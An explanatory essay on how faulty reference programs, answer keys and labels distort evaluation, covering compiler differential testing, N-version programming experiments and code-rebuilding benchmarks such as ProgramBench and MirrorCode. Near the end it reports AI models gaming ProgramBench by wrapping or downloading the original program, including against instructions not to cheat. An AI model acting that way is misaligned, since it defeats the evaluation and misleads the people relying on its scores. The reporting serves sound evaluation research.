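# When One Reference Defines Correctness: How Errors in Reference Programs, Answer Keys and Labels Pass to AI Models

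## How a reference answer comes to define correctness

A reference is a stored piece of work that people treat as correct, such as a program, an exam answer, a software patch, a database query or a label on a picture. They judge other work by comparing it with the reference, and take agreement as proof that the work is right. Engineers check a new program against the old one it replaces, and examiners mark papers against an answer key. AI researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a reference called the gold answer. The comparison takes almost no effort and a machine can run it millions of times, but it makes no allowance for faults in the reference. Medical researchers judge diagnostic tests the same way, and call the resulting distortion "imperfect gold standard bias". As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, researchers assume that the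 reference standard is 100% accurate, so they count every disagreement as an error in the new test.

Some references do define correctness. Until May 2019 a metal cylinder in a vault defined the kilogram, the last unit of measurement based on a physical object, according to the US standards institute NIST. Scientists took the cylinder out three times in nearly 130 years to compare it with its copies, and found that a difference of about 50 micrograms had developed. Nobody could tell whether the cylinder had lost mass or the copies had gained it, National Geographic (2018) reported, because the cylinder weighed exactly one kilogram by definition. A gold answer, by contrast, can be wrong, because the sum of two numbers, for example, doesn't depend on what the answer key contains.

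### Specifications and why complete ones are rare

A fuller way to define correctness is with a specification, which describes what a program must do. The specification for a phone app that filters nuisance calls might require it to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update the list every few days and refuse any incoming call from a number on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner, who says that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". This means that when a program doesn't match its specification, engineers change the program. Turner admits that this is an idealisation, since people also revise specifications that don't match what the client wanted.

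Turning what a client wants into a complete specification is hard even for tiny tasks. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both interpretations are reasonable, and only the person who made the request can choose between them.

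A formal specification, written in a notation that a computer can check, removes the ambiguity but may still be wrong. Lahiri describes one for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and ruled out repeats, but it did not require the result to contain all the common elements, so the empty list always satisfied it. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong" before an automated check revealed the flaw.

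The other obstacle is the expense of writing specifications, which *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) names as the main limit on formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what it should. *AuXSpec* (2026) adds that this obstacle matters more as AI models get better at writing code and proving it correct, since a proof is only as good as the statement it proves. Researchers now train models to write specifications too, but someone must then check them. Lahiri's proposed measure checks them against stored pairs of inputs and outputs. A good specification accepts the stored outputs and rejects altered ones. The stored outputs are themselves references, so the measure relies on references to check the specifications that might have replaced them.

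### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. They call whatever decides whether an output is right a test oracle, a term that dates from 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. According to the survey, researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of test inputs, but none of that work helps anyone judge the outputs. Of the 694 publications on oracles it counted from 1978 to 2012, 317 dealt with oracles built from formal specifications. Yet practitioners "do not often write specifications at all", and those that exist soon go out of date.

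Testers therefore derive an oracle from something they already have. They may use the previous version of the program, assuming that its old functions worked. They may also have a second team write the program independently and compare the two, an idea that grew into differential testing, in which several implementations receive the same input. In Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020), Hillel Wayne gives the example of a programmer who tests a new, fast multiplication routine by feeding it random numbers and comparing its results with ordinary multiplication. Wayne adds that the comparison makes sense only if the oracle is more likely to be right than the thing under test.

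An oracle can accept an incorrect output (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Cem Kaner gives an example of each in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. A program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 is broken, but a test that checks only the number accepts its answer of 4. A test that requires a printer to produce a page within a minute fails a printer that was correctly finishing someone else's long document first.

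The survey defines the same distinction formally, using a ground truth, *G*, that always gives the right verdict. It notes that nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases. An oracle *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right by *G*, so it makes no false acceptances. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right by *G*, so it makes no false rejections. Lahiri uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round for specifications, so "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are less ambiguous.

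### Three faults in a reference

A reference can be wrong. On 1 May 1982, about 300,000 American students took the SAT, a university admissions test. In one question, they had to work out how many revolutions a small circle makes when it rolls around a circle three times as large until its centre returns to its starting point. The answer key gave 3, the ratio of the circumferences. That would be right if the small circle rolled the same distance along a straight line, but going around the large circle adds one more revolution, so the answer is 4, which was not among the five options. Three students found the mistake separately, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982), and the College Board rescored the mathematics section without the question. Most scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by at most 10 points on a scale from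 200 to 800.

Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983), in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, found that one could call the question ambiguous because it does not specify a frame of reference. The small circle does turn three times relative to the line that joins the two centres.

An incomplete reference gives only one of several correct answers. If a quiz asks for a prime number between 10 and 20 and the answer sheet lists only 13, a strict marker rejects 11, 17 and 19. Because 13 is correct, the only errors the sheet causes are false rejections.

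Incidental detail is a feature of the reference that the task never asked for but the grader checks anyway. An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of function and structure is a screwdriver, which can have a plastic handle, be made entirely of metal or run on electricity, and still drive screws. An inspector who uses a plastic-handled screwdriver as the standard and rejects a metal one is checking the handle instead of the function. The fix is to stop checking the handle, whereas an incomplete reference, such as the quiz's answer sheet, needs more answers added.

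AI benchmarks have similar faults. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical screen to flag suspicious items and then inspected them by hand. The most common fault was a label that followed the rule used to build the benchmark instead of identifying the better answer. For example, some RM-Bench items pair an answer forced to be brief, which is labeled as better, with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw, even though the brevity can reduce an answer's quality more than the flaw does. Other items had wrong labels copied from older benchmarks, or had no single best answer.

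### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's gold answers is wrong. On the remaining items, a share of 1 − *e*, the key is sound, and a model earns the mark by being right, which happens with probability *a*. On the wrongly keyed items it earns the mark only by giving the same wrong answer as the key, with probability *m*. Its expected score *S* is the sum of the two parts:

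*S* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*·*m*

A perfect model (*a* = 1, *m* = 0) scores 1 − *e*, while a model that reproduces the whole key, errors included (*a* = 1, *m* = 1), scores 1. *TamilEOT* (2026) estimates the perfect model's score, which I call the ceiling, for a dataset used to train models to detect when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. About 97.1% of the test labels are correct, so a model could score much higher than that only by agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The best model scores 86.13%, well below the ceiling. The estimate rests on one listener's verdicts on 197 clips, three of which turned out to be wrong.

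The ceiling does less harm than what can happen beneath it. Take a benchmark on which 5% of the keys are wrong, and two models:

| Model | *a* | *m* | Marks from sound keys | Marks from wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 2% | 91.2% | 0.1% | 91.3% |
| B | 94% | 60% | 89.3% | 3.0% | 92.3% |

Model B ranks first but is the worse model. It repeats the key's mistake on 60% of the wrongly keyed items, so it can be right on at most 40% of them, and its true accuracy is at most 91.3%. If model A does as well on those items as on the rest, it is right 96% of the time. It would then be more reliable than the key, which is right 95% of the time, and Wayne's condition for using an oracle would no longer hold.

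In general, B overtakes A when *e*(*m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>) exceeds (1 − *e*)(*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>). With these figures, that happens once slightly more than 3.3% of the keys are wrong. If both models matched wrong keys equally often, the gap between them would shrink but their order would stay the same. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed a similar pattern when two medical diagnostic tests were compared against one imperfect reference. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors closely tracked those of the reference and the other's did not.

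Whether a score is too low or too high also depends on how far the classifier shares the reference's errors. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated yes-or-no classifiers and found that reference errors unrelated to the classifier's own tend to understate its accuracy, while strongly shared errors overstate it. The formula gives the same pattern, because on yes-or-no items any wrong answer matches a wrong key. If a reference is wrong on 10% of items, a classifier that is right on 80%, with unrelated errors, scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A second classifier that repeats every error in the reference and gets 80% of the other items right scores 82%, although it is right on only 72% of all items.

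The formula assumes that each item has exactly one right answer and that the grader recognises every match. These assumptions fail when references are incomplete or include incidental detail, because the model then loses marks for correct answers. If the grader wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct answers, the first term shrinks to (1 − *e*)*a*(1 − *f*). The formula also gives only an expected score, and on a 200-question test, chance can easily produce a one-point lead, which is two questions. Wrong keys may also cluster on hard items, where model A would probably answer fewer than its usual 96% correctly.

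### Mismeasuring a model and changing it

The errors discussed so far affect only how models are measured. They can change scores a lot without changing the ranking much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult pictures, using only the pictures that come from the older ImageNet collection. Accepting corrected answers alongside the original labels raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's apparent errors had been on pictures for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. Under a stricter scoring, the top ten models moved by two places at most, as the formula predicts if strong models match wrong labels at similar rates.

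A bad reference can also change the model if developers train on it or use it to choose which version to keep. In dentistry, one set of labels can have both effects. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the root tips of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was a human reading of the same image that the system received. One commercial product family found 92.3% of the lesions that two readers had marked on the same X-rays, but only 47.9% in another study that used independent three-dimensional scans as the reference. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap.

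Readers of flat X-rays usually miss small lesions. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that some missed lesions still leave a trace in the image's texture, and argue that a model trained on the readers' labels should learn to disregard it. This argument does not rest on measurements of a trained model.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring how label errors affect the systems trained on them. The task is to pick the intended meaning of a word in its sentence. The researchers had language models relabel a standard training corpus, changing 21% of the labels, and trained older kinds of systems on the result. Those systems then scored higher even against the original human annotation of a separate test set, so at least some of the old labels had been lowering their scores.

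The same paper describes how to check whether a model has memorised the answer key by correcting the public test labels and seeing whether its accuracy drops on the items whose labels changed. Rescoring with corrected labels immediately fixes the measurement, but it does not fix a model that has learned the reference's mistakes. That risk is greater in reinforcement learning, where a program compares each answer with a reference and the result becomes the reward.

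## Compilers tested against one another

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. A fault in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong results, and the programmer may look for the mistake in their own code. Stored answers are of little use for testing compilers at scale, because engineers who generate test programs at random don't know what those programs should print. But C has many compilers, and engineers can use them as references for one another.

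In 1981 the computer scientists Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed a similar remedy for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance, which was to compare the program's output with that of a second, independently written program. They called the second program a pseudo-oracle because it can be wrong too.

### From a random program to a bug report

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL applied this idea to C compilers. A generator writes random C programs by choosing among the options that C's grammar allows at each step, with preset probabilities. McKeeman lists seven levels of quality for these programs. Programs at the lowest level are strings of random characters, which rarely get past the compiler's first stage, where text is split into words and symbols. Programs at the higher levels compile and run,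 and the best ones print their variables at the end so that the results from different compilers can be compared.

Each compiler then translates the same program, and the translated versions run. A script keeps the program for inspection if the outputs differ or if DIGITAL's compiler crashes or never finishes, since a crash is never correct. If all the outputs match, the script discards the program.

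Two correct compilers may produce different results from the same program because the C standard does not specify the result of certain operations, such as shifting a number by more places than it has bits. After each disagreement, the generator therefore rewrote the program with a check around every arithmetic operation and ran it again. If a check failed, the script discarded the program.

The remaining programs are too long to be useful to developers, so another script shrinks them. It tries 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and keeps each one that preserves the failure. It stops when a full round of attempts leaves the program unchanged. This typically reduces 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations. One of the faults DIGITAL found can be reproduced with a single expression, `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which divides *x*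 by itself unless *x* is zero, and otherwise gives 1. For whole numbers the answer is always 1, but one compiler got it wrong.

When a program has only one valid meaning, two different outputs can't both be right, so a disagreement proves that at least one compiler has a fault, but not which one. At DIGITAL most of the faults were in the comparison compilers, so engineers who assumed those were correct would often have blamed the wrong compiler. Matching outputs don't prove that the compilers are correct, because they may all have the same fault. In that case, the script discards the program that could have exposed it.

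### Csmith and the vote among compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a more ambitious generator designed to produce only programs with exactly one meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which leave a program with no meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Compilers use this freedom. Several treated the comparison (*x* + 1) > *x* as always true, even though they also computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. The standard permits both because it does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows.

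Csmith avoids these hazards partly by leaving out some language features, such as functions that call themselves. It also analyses each new fragment of code before adding it, and drops the fragment if, for example, the program might change a variable twice in an undefined order. For hazards that depend on values, it adds protection that works while the program runs, wrapping arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow and keeping list positions within bounds. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its global variables, and any difference in the checksum points to a compiler fault.

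The generator can also be faulty. According to Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011), development versions of Csmith sometimes produced programs with undefined behaviour that still compiled and ran without trouble. Two correct compilers could have disagreed on such a program because the test itself was invalid. Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs without running them, exposed the problem, and Csmith's developers fixed it before release.

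Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of those 79 bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. Even CompCert, a compiler whose developers had mathematically proved much of it correct, had faults in its unproved parts. Its formal description of one processor also omitted a limit on the size of a number, which led CompCert to generate invalid instructions. After its developers responded to the reports, the researchers used about six years of processor time to test the version under development and found no more wrong code.

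Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of three or more compilers and suspected those in the minority of being at fault. They also checked the programs behind the failures by hand. They never saw a majority produce the same wrong output, or even two unrelated compilers do so. They suggest this is because most faults lie in the stages that optimise a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. They concluded that a fault shared by all the compilers was unlikely, but acknowledged that their method could not have detected one.

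Their argument is reasonable for the faults that Csmith looks for. If compilers often shared optimisation faults, some would presumably affect two compilers out of three, and the hand checks would have caught them. The argument is weaker for misreadings of the standard that every team could share. The researchers say Csmith is poor at finding gaps in conformance to the standard.

The compilers must also be unrelated for this reasoning to work. *ParityFuzz* (2026) notes that some tools compare different compilers, while others compare one compiler's outputs at different optimisation levels, the settings that control how much it optimises a program for speed. *GapForge* (2026) used the second, less demanding method, comparing one compiler at four levels, and still found five failures in GCC and seven in LLVM in 24 hours. But Yang and colleagues describe a bug that this method would miss. A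 version of GCC shipped with the Ubuntu operating system mistranslated a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The function returned true at every optimisation level, so comparing the levels would not have revealed the bug.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Engineers of safety-critical systems have used the same kind of vote while a system is running. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority output. This should make the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't make another's more likely.

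Suppose three versions each fail on a share *p* of inputs. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* at 1%, this is about 0.03%, or one input in 3,400. When the output is yes or no, two wrong versions always agree, so this is also the rate of wrong majorities. With longer outputs, such as Csmith's checksums, two wrong answers may differ, leaving no majority.

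Now suppose that each version still fails on 1% of inputs, but a fault common to all of them causes failures on 0.2% of inputs, and the other 0.8% are independent. Every vote on that 0.2% goes wrong. More versions reduce only the part that comes from independent faults:

| Each version fails on 1% of inputs | Majority fails, three versions | Majority fails, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 0.03% | 0.001% |
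| A fault in every version causes 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Adding versions cannot bring the majority's failure rate below the rate of the shared fault. With three versions, the fault makes the majority fail about seven times as often as it would if the versions failed independently, and with five versions about 200 times as often. If the versions give the same wrong answer, checking for disagreements would not reveal the error.

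### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each student received 15 sample inputs with their expected outputs. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

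The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 yes-or-no and similar results with those of a 28th program, which they called the gold program, and counted any difference as a failure. The gold program came from an earlier experiment, where it had run on several million tests. No more than eight of the 27 versions ever disagreed with it on the same input, whereas all 27 would have disagreed if it alone had been wrong. Knight and Leveson accepted that all 28 programs might share a fault, but pointed out that this would only strengthen their conclusion.

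Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. About half of the faults found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer had checked for only one of those angles.

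Programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes a difference in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment, calling its programming process casual and its 200 acceptance tests inadequate. They cited their own later experiment, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a vote fails when versions fail on the same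 input, and faults in quite different parts of two programs can cause that. The critics' experiment had not tested whether versions failed independently. A NASA study of 20 programs had tested this and found that they did not, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in that study.

Voting did reduce failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. But the failure rates they published for each version imply that an average group of three would have failed on only about one input per million if the versions had failed independently. The shortfall is most serious in aviation, where Knight and Leveson give the usual requirement for critical systems as at most one failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental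 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

Some engineers had also proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting an output as correct whenever they agreed. Two earlier experiments on N-version programming had relied on this rule, so they could not have detected an error that the versions shared. Other systems act only when the versions disagree, which is safer. Knight and Leveson describe railway signalling around Gothenburg, Sweden, where the lights turn red if two programs give different results. Nobody has to know which program is wrong, although a shared fault can still leave a light green.

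### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests. When those 48 were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. On 429 inputs, two or more versions failed together, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Many versions failed on exactly the same inputs, even though they came from different companies' agents or used different languages.

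Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 groups never failed. The published figures imply that the other 5,452 groups failed on an average of about 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419. Almost every group that failed therefore did so on nearly the same number of inputs, as one would expect if two of its three members shared a fault.

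The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, found in many versions, was to compute the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the first circle is much larger than the second.

Other failures depended on the reference, a new Python program that the researchers had checked with 82 tests of their own. The specification doesn't settle whether a program should measure an angle from the inside or the outside. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the required rounding rule gives different answers in borderline cases. The reference measured from the inside, so versions that measured from the outside failed. If the specification allows both, these were false rejections caused by an incidental detail of the reference.

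It is still unclear whether a shared specification causes shared faults more generally. Knight and Leveson blamed none of the common faults they examined on their specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Shape of Code says that people often raise the possibility, but that no known published study tests it.

### Putting the standard to the test

In *JEST*, Park, An and colleagues (2021) tested the official standard for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The standard, ECMAScript, describes in English, step by step, what an engine (a program that runs JavaScript) should do. The standard and the engines change together, and Park and colleagues treated both as fallible. They call their method N+1-version testing because it compares *N* engines with one standard.

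The testing tool JEST uses software that turns the text of the JavaScript standard into a program that can run JavaScript. JEST generated small test programs, ran each one according to the standard and recorded the result as a set of checks. It then ran the tests on four JavaScript engines. If one or two engines failed a test, JEST flagged those engines as the likely source of the error, and if most failed, it flagged the standard.

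One test compared the number 42 with an object that raises an error when an engine tries to convert it to a simple value. All the engines correctly stopped with the error. Under the standard, the result was "false", because the text was missing a question mark, the symbol that tells an engine to check for errors at that step. The mistake had been there for nearly five years.

In total Park and colleagues found 44 bugs in the engines and 27 in the standard. They checked by hand which side was wrong, and the split was clean:

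| Engines that failed the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in an engine | 38 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bugs in the standard | 0 | 0 | 10 | 17 |

Of the 27 bugs in the standard, the ECMAScript committee had already corrected 26 in its draft of the next edition, and it confirmed the other one. In these cases the engineers changed the specification to match the programs, the opposite of what one would expect from Turner's "correctness jurisdiction".

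Google's V8 had only two bugs, the fewest of the four engines, and both came from reproducing errors in the standard. For example, the standard listed certain properties of functions in the wrong order, and V8 followed that order while the other three engines did not. If the other three had followed it too, all four would have passed the test and JEST would not have detected the error.

Sometimes engineers want a new program to reproduce an old one's behaviour, faults included. When a company retires a compiler, its customers' programs may depend on that compiler's quirks, so McKeeman recommends differential testing to flag every result that has changed, "correct or not". Engineers then treat the old compiler's results as the standard without checking them against other compilers, as developers do with GCC when they test a new compiler against it alone.

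## Programs rebuilt to match an original

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set 16 AI agents to write a C compiler from scratch, with the GCC compiler as the reference. As Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and worked in parallel on shared code, without internet access. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The new compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the one GCC's developers use to stress-test their own compiler.

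### GCC as the known-good compiler

At first each agent picked a different failing test to fix. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which is one enormous program. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by mixing the two compilers. A script built most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler, then joined them into one kernel. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside the selected files. If it failed, the agent rebuilt some of the selected files with GCC and tried again. If one of 64 files is at fault and each attempt clears half of the suspects, six attempts are enough to find it. This method let the agents work on different bugs in different files. Some failures appeared only when the new compiler built both files in a particular pair, so finding those took a further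 search.

This method requires only that a kernel built entirely with GCC works, which anyone can check by booting one. GCC itself can have bugs, and the Csmith study showed that it does. The new compiler can translate a file differently from GCC as long as the kernel runs, because the script doesn't compare the instructions that the two compilers produce. Most incidental details of GCC's output therefore don't matter.

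The check also misses any error the new compiler makes in a function that never runs during the check. And if some kernel code works only because of a quirk in GCC, a compiler without that quirk fails the check, even if it follows the C standard exactly. That is reasonable for a compiler meant to build Linux, and Carlini had asked for GCC compatibility from the start.

The new compiler cannot fully replace GCC. It fails to build some projects, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. On one family of processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes to start up. The new compiler's version was more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. Carlini tried to fix several of these limitations, but new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

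Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the project a milestone, but argues that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem. Lattner expects the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suites, and cites its list of reported bugs as support. No controlled comparison backs up this reading, but it fits Carlini's account of a compiler that passes 99% of most test suites and still can't build every real project. Carlini also warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

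Lattner also concludes that Claude learned from the code of GCC and LLVM and in effect translated large parts of both into Rust. If so, GCC influenced the new compiler twice, first as training material and then as the reference. Comparing the new compiler with GCC would miss any fault that Claude had copied from GCC.

### A filter that makes the original right

*ProgramBench*, a benchmark from the technology company Meta, uses a much stricter comparison than Carlini's script, which checked only whether the kernel worked. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) took 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. For each one, an AI model receives the finished program and its documentation, but not its source code. The model can run the original any number of times within a six-hour time limit. It must then write a new program,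 in any programming language, that behaves identically. Hidden tests check what the new program prints, which files it creates and whether it returns the right exit code (a number that reports success or failure).

Another AI agent writes those tests. Unlike the model being tested, it can read the original's source code. It runs the original on many inputs and turns the observed behavior into checks. It also tracks which lines of the original the tests have run and adds tests for the rest. About a fifth of the tests come from the projects' own test suites. The agent has to revise any test that the original fails, and a final filter discards tests that the original still doesn't pass every time. It also discards tests that a dummy program passes, since these would accept almost anything.

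Removing tests that the original program fails is reasonable, because when a mature program fails a test written by an AI agent, the test is probably wrong. But this filter also removes tests that fail because the program has a bug.

Suppose a tool's documentation says it counts the lines in a file, but the tool misses the last line when the file doesn't end with a line break, so it prints 2 for a file of three lines. A test that expects 3 fails on the original, so the agent must change or discard it, while a test that expects 2 stays. A new program that prints 3, as the documentation requires, then fails the remaining test. Correcting a bug can therefore lower a program's score but never raise it, while the original scores 100% however many bugs it has. Even a test that the original's developers wrote is removed if their program fails it.

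Yang, Lieret and colleagues accept this consequence. They treat the original as "the complete specification" and call any solution that fails a test "definitively incorrect". The original's outputs serve as the answer keys, and by this definition none of them can be wrong.

An automatic checker makes the tests even stricter. It flags tests as too weak if, for example, they check only the exit code or look for very short text. It also flags any test that accepts either of two results. One flagged test would have accepted a command beginning with the name of either GCC or Clang. Whether both are acceptable depends on what the user needs, but the checker requires the one that the original program printed. In a comparison on four models, tests written with the help of these checks were 20 to 30 percentage points harder to pass, and the models' ranking stayed the same. The stable ranking is reassuring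 for anyone choosing among those four, but it does not show how much of the extra difficulty comes from catching real faults and how much from requiring one of several good answers.

Many of the tests would suit any good program of the same kind. One test for the compression tool zstd damages a compressed file and checks that the tool detects the damage. Another, for the database DuckDB, imports a small table and checks that a search for values above 150 returns Bob but not Alice, whose value is lower.

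### Whether a model can discover every quirk

The main defence of ProgramBench is that a model can discover everything the tests check. Each test runs the original program with some input and records the result, and a model could run the same command and see the same result. Yang, Lieret and colleagues define an unfair test as one that checks a detail that the instructions don't mention and the model has no way to discover. By that definition, a test of the missing last line is fair.

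They also audited the benchmark and found that no test used a command or setting missing from the documentation. They looked for output that might depend on how a programmer happened to write the original: the last digits of decimal calculations, the order in which a program lists unordered items, and the rounding of a drawing to positions on the screen. They judged that such output could plausibly appear in the tests of five programs, including a calculator and a molecular simulator, but when they inspected those tests by hand, they found none that depended on it.

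The count of five may be too low, because the benchmark also includes the programming languages PHP and Lua and the databases SQLite and DuckDB, all of which can print the results of decimal arithmetic. More importantly, the audit looked for arbitrary details, not bugs. The tool that miscounts lines would have passed, because its output is the same every time and its command is documented.

A model that is free to explore the original program can also miss some of its behaviours because there are too many to try. A command with 20 on/off settings can be run in more than a million ways on a single input file. The agent that writes the tests can find an odd case by reading the source code, but the model has to guess that it exists. Yang, Lieret and colleagues acknowledge this and regard thorough exploration as part of the skill they want to measure. Some models explore very little. OpenAI's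 GPT 5.4 typically ran 17 commands per program, including those it used to write the new code.

How much a few quirks matter depends on the scoring. ProgramBench counts a program as solved only if the new version passes every test, and the median program has 770 of them. Imagine a model that rebuilds everything correctly but doesn't copy quirks, and suppose that tests of quirks are scattered at random among programs with 770 tests each:

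| Share of tests that require a quirk | Tests passed | Programs solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 46% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.04% |

If one test in a thousand requires a quirk, this model fails more than half of the programs. In practice, quirks probably cluster in certain programs, so more of the others would be solvable.

When Meta published the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had solved a single program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Averaged over all programs, the best models passed about half of the tests. Quirks can't explain much of a gap that large, so most of the failures were probably real errors by the models. These scores are months old, and newer models are likely to do better. As scores approach 100%, quirks will account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

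The tests also miss some faults. Across a sample of 100 programs, they ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own test suites. A new program can therefore differ from the original in what it does for the roughly 20% of lines that the tests don't run, and still pass every test. Running a line once also doesn't show that it works for every input.

### MirrorCode and one test in 2,001

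The easiest way to do well on a benchmark that rewards matching an original program is to submit the original. In early trials of ProgramBench, some models submitted a thin wrapper that passed every command to the original program, and others downloaded the source code. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20% to 36% of the programs. The researchers now block internet access and delete copies of the original before running the tests.

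A second benchmark, *MirrorCode*, prevents wrapping by scoring each new program on a separate system where the original is absent. The research institute Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help. Its 25 programs include interpreters, compression tools and software for biologists. As in ProgramBench, the model can run the original but not read its code. It also receives example inputs and can check its work against some of the tests, while the rest, 34% on average, stay hidden. A program passes a test only if it prints exactly the same text as the original, including on the separate channel for error messages. A new program that correctly rejects a bad file but words the error message differently therefore fails the test.

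The two teams at first tried to keep the task fair in different ways. According to Yang, Lieret and colleagues, the first version of MirrorCode used four programs that its developers picked by hand because a human engineer could plausibly rebuild them from the information given. The developers preferred programs whose behaviour and documentation resembled a specification over those that would need detective work. This selection should leave fewer strange behaviours to copy. ProgramBench's researchers rejected the approach because people disagree about which behaviours matter, and checking by hand would take too long for 200 programs and nearly 250,000 tests.

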